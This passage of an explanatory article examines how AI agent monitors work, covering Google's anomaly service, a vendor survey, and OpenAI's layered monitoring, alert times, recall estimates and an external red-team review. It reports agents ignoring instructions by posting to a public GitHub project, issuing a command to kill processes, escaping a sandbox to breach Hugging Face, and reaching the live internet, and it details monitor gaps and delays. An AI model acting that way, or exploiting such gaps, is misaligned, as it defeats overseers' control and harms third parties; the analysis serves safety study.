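The two-step design also limits what the language model can find. If the first layer looked only at call volume and repetition, it would not flag the payment to account 31, and the language model would never compare the account with the supplier register. The overview doesn't list all the features that the first layer uses, so there may be others that would reveal the attack.

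Google's documentation describes the service as "near real-time", though PYMNTS's *Google Brings All Enterprise AI Agent Tools Under One Roof* described it as working "in real time" when it launched in April 2026. The documentation says the analysis runs separately from the agent, so it doesn't delay the request it examines. An application can retrieve the findings and block later tool calls if the severity and probability exceed chosen limits. This might stop the copying of a catalogue halfway through, but it would probably be too late to stop a single instant payment.

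Google is also working on a way for customers to describe anomalies in plain language and combine these descriptions with fixed rules. According to Help Net Security, customers will be able to test their rules on past traffic. For example, an invoice company could require every payment to match the supplier register.

### Difficulty defining normal behaviour

A statistical monitor needs a definition of normal behaviour, and many companies appear to lack one for their agents. In November 2026, Abnormal AI, which sells security products based on behavioural monitoring, published a survey of 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. IT Brew reports that 43.6% of them had difficulty defining normal agent behaviour.

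Abnormal AI reports that 46% of survey respondents rated their organisations "not at all effective" at establishing what is normal for agents, while about two in five rated theirs very or extremely effective, according to Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*. Respondents were rating their own organisations, and the survey's sponsor benefits if companies believe they need help with monitoring. The survey is evidence that security staff find the task difficult, but it doesn't measure how well any monitor works.

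Patricia Titus, an Abnormal AI executive, told IT Brew that many organisations don't know which agents they have or who is responsible for them. Without this information, a company can't easily collect normal trajectories for benign-only training or decide whether an unusual action was authorised.

### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

OpenAI has published several accounts of monitoring its own agents. One of them, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), describes a model that can work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not revealed. In one case, OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, but it also submitted them to a public GitHub project.

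OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to let the agent continue. OpenAI tested it by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity.

The July account gives no count of the actions the safeguards caught or missed, and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replay. The severity judgements also depended partly on luck. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the following weeks. This is encouraging, but OpenAI could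 report only what it noticed. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since tried to reduce unnecessary interruptions, though it gives no false-positive rate.

By August, OpenAI had also acknowledged gaps in coverage. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that monitoring had focused on internal deployments and major training runs, and had not covered every training run or other use of a model with tools. A monitor has zero recall for activity it does not cover, however well it performs elsewhere. For models at least as capable as one named Sol, OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. For a more capable model, Astra, it requires monitoring of all use with tools.

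OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a system with four automated layers followed by human responders. The first layer is a set of activation probes. In the second, a reviewer model reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool calls. In the third, an investigative agent can read the full transcript and reconstruct the sequence of events. The fourth is an automated investigation.

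OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that passes the probes to further review, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*. Such a sample can be used to estimate the probes' recall. Suppose the probes catch 140 real incidents and the review finds 3 more in the sample. The estimated number of misses is 3/0.05 = 60, so recall is about 140/200, or 70%. But with only three incidents in the sample, the true recall could be anywhere from about 44% to 92%. It would be lower still if the further review also missed incidents.

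OpenAI skips the probes and uses the reviewer model directly for major reinforcement learning runs and internal use of Codex, its coding agent. The reviewer model checks them at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, because a single turn of a long-running agent can contain many actions.

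### What happened after OpenAI's alarms

In August, OpenAI said that it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags suspicious activity. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent could therefore keep working for up to an hour after the system flags a problem. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers.

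OpenAI tested its expanded monitor by replaying the records of an incident earlier in 2026, in which its agents left their sandbox, an isolated test environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitor alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox. In the original incident, the agents took more than 30 hours after leaving the sandbox to breach Hugging Face, so staff would have had plenty of time to intervene.

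But OpenAI had expanded the monitor after this incident, knowing what had happened. The replay shows that the new system would probably catch the same attack again, which is weaker evidence than catching a novel one. In a second, new incident in September, a model in training reached the live internet. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, so staff could investigate during the training run.

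The September alarm is good evidence that the system can detect a real breach without advance information about it. But one success isn't enough to estimate a detection rate, and OpenAI can only describe incidents it has discovered. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes combining monitoring with sandboxes and safeguards that block actions, and Snowflake uses its detector alongside limited permissions and approval requirements.

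*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise in which staff of METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, examined part of OpenAI's monitoring system. They estimated how much agent activity OpenAI monitored as of 21 July and found several weaknesses. They did not assess the changes that OpenAI was then making, so their findings can't confirm the results that the company reported in October. In *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI treats monitoring as one of three sources of evidence, together with fixed tests and adversarial audits, and acknowledges that each has limits.
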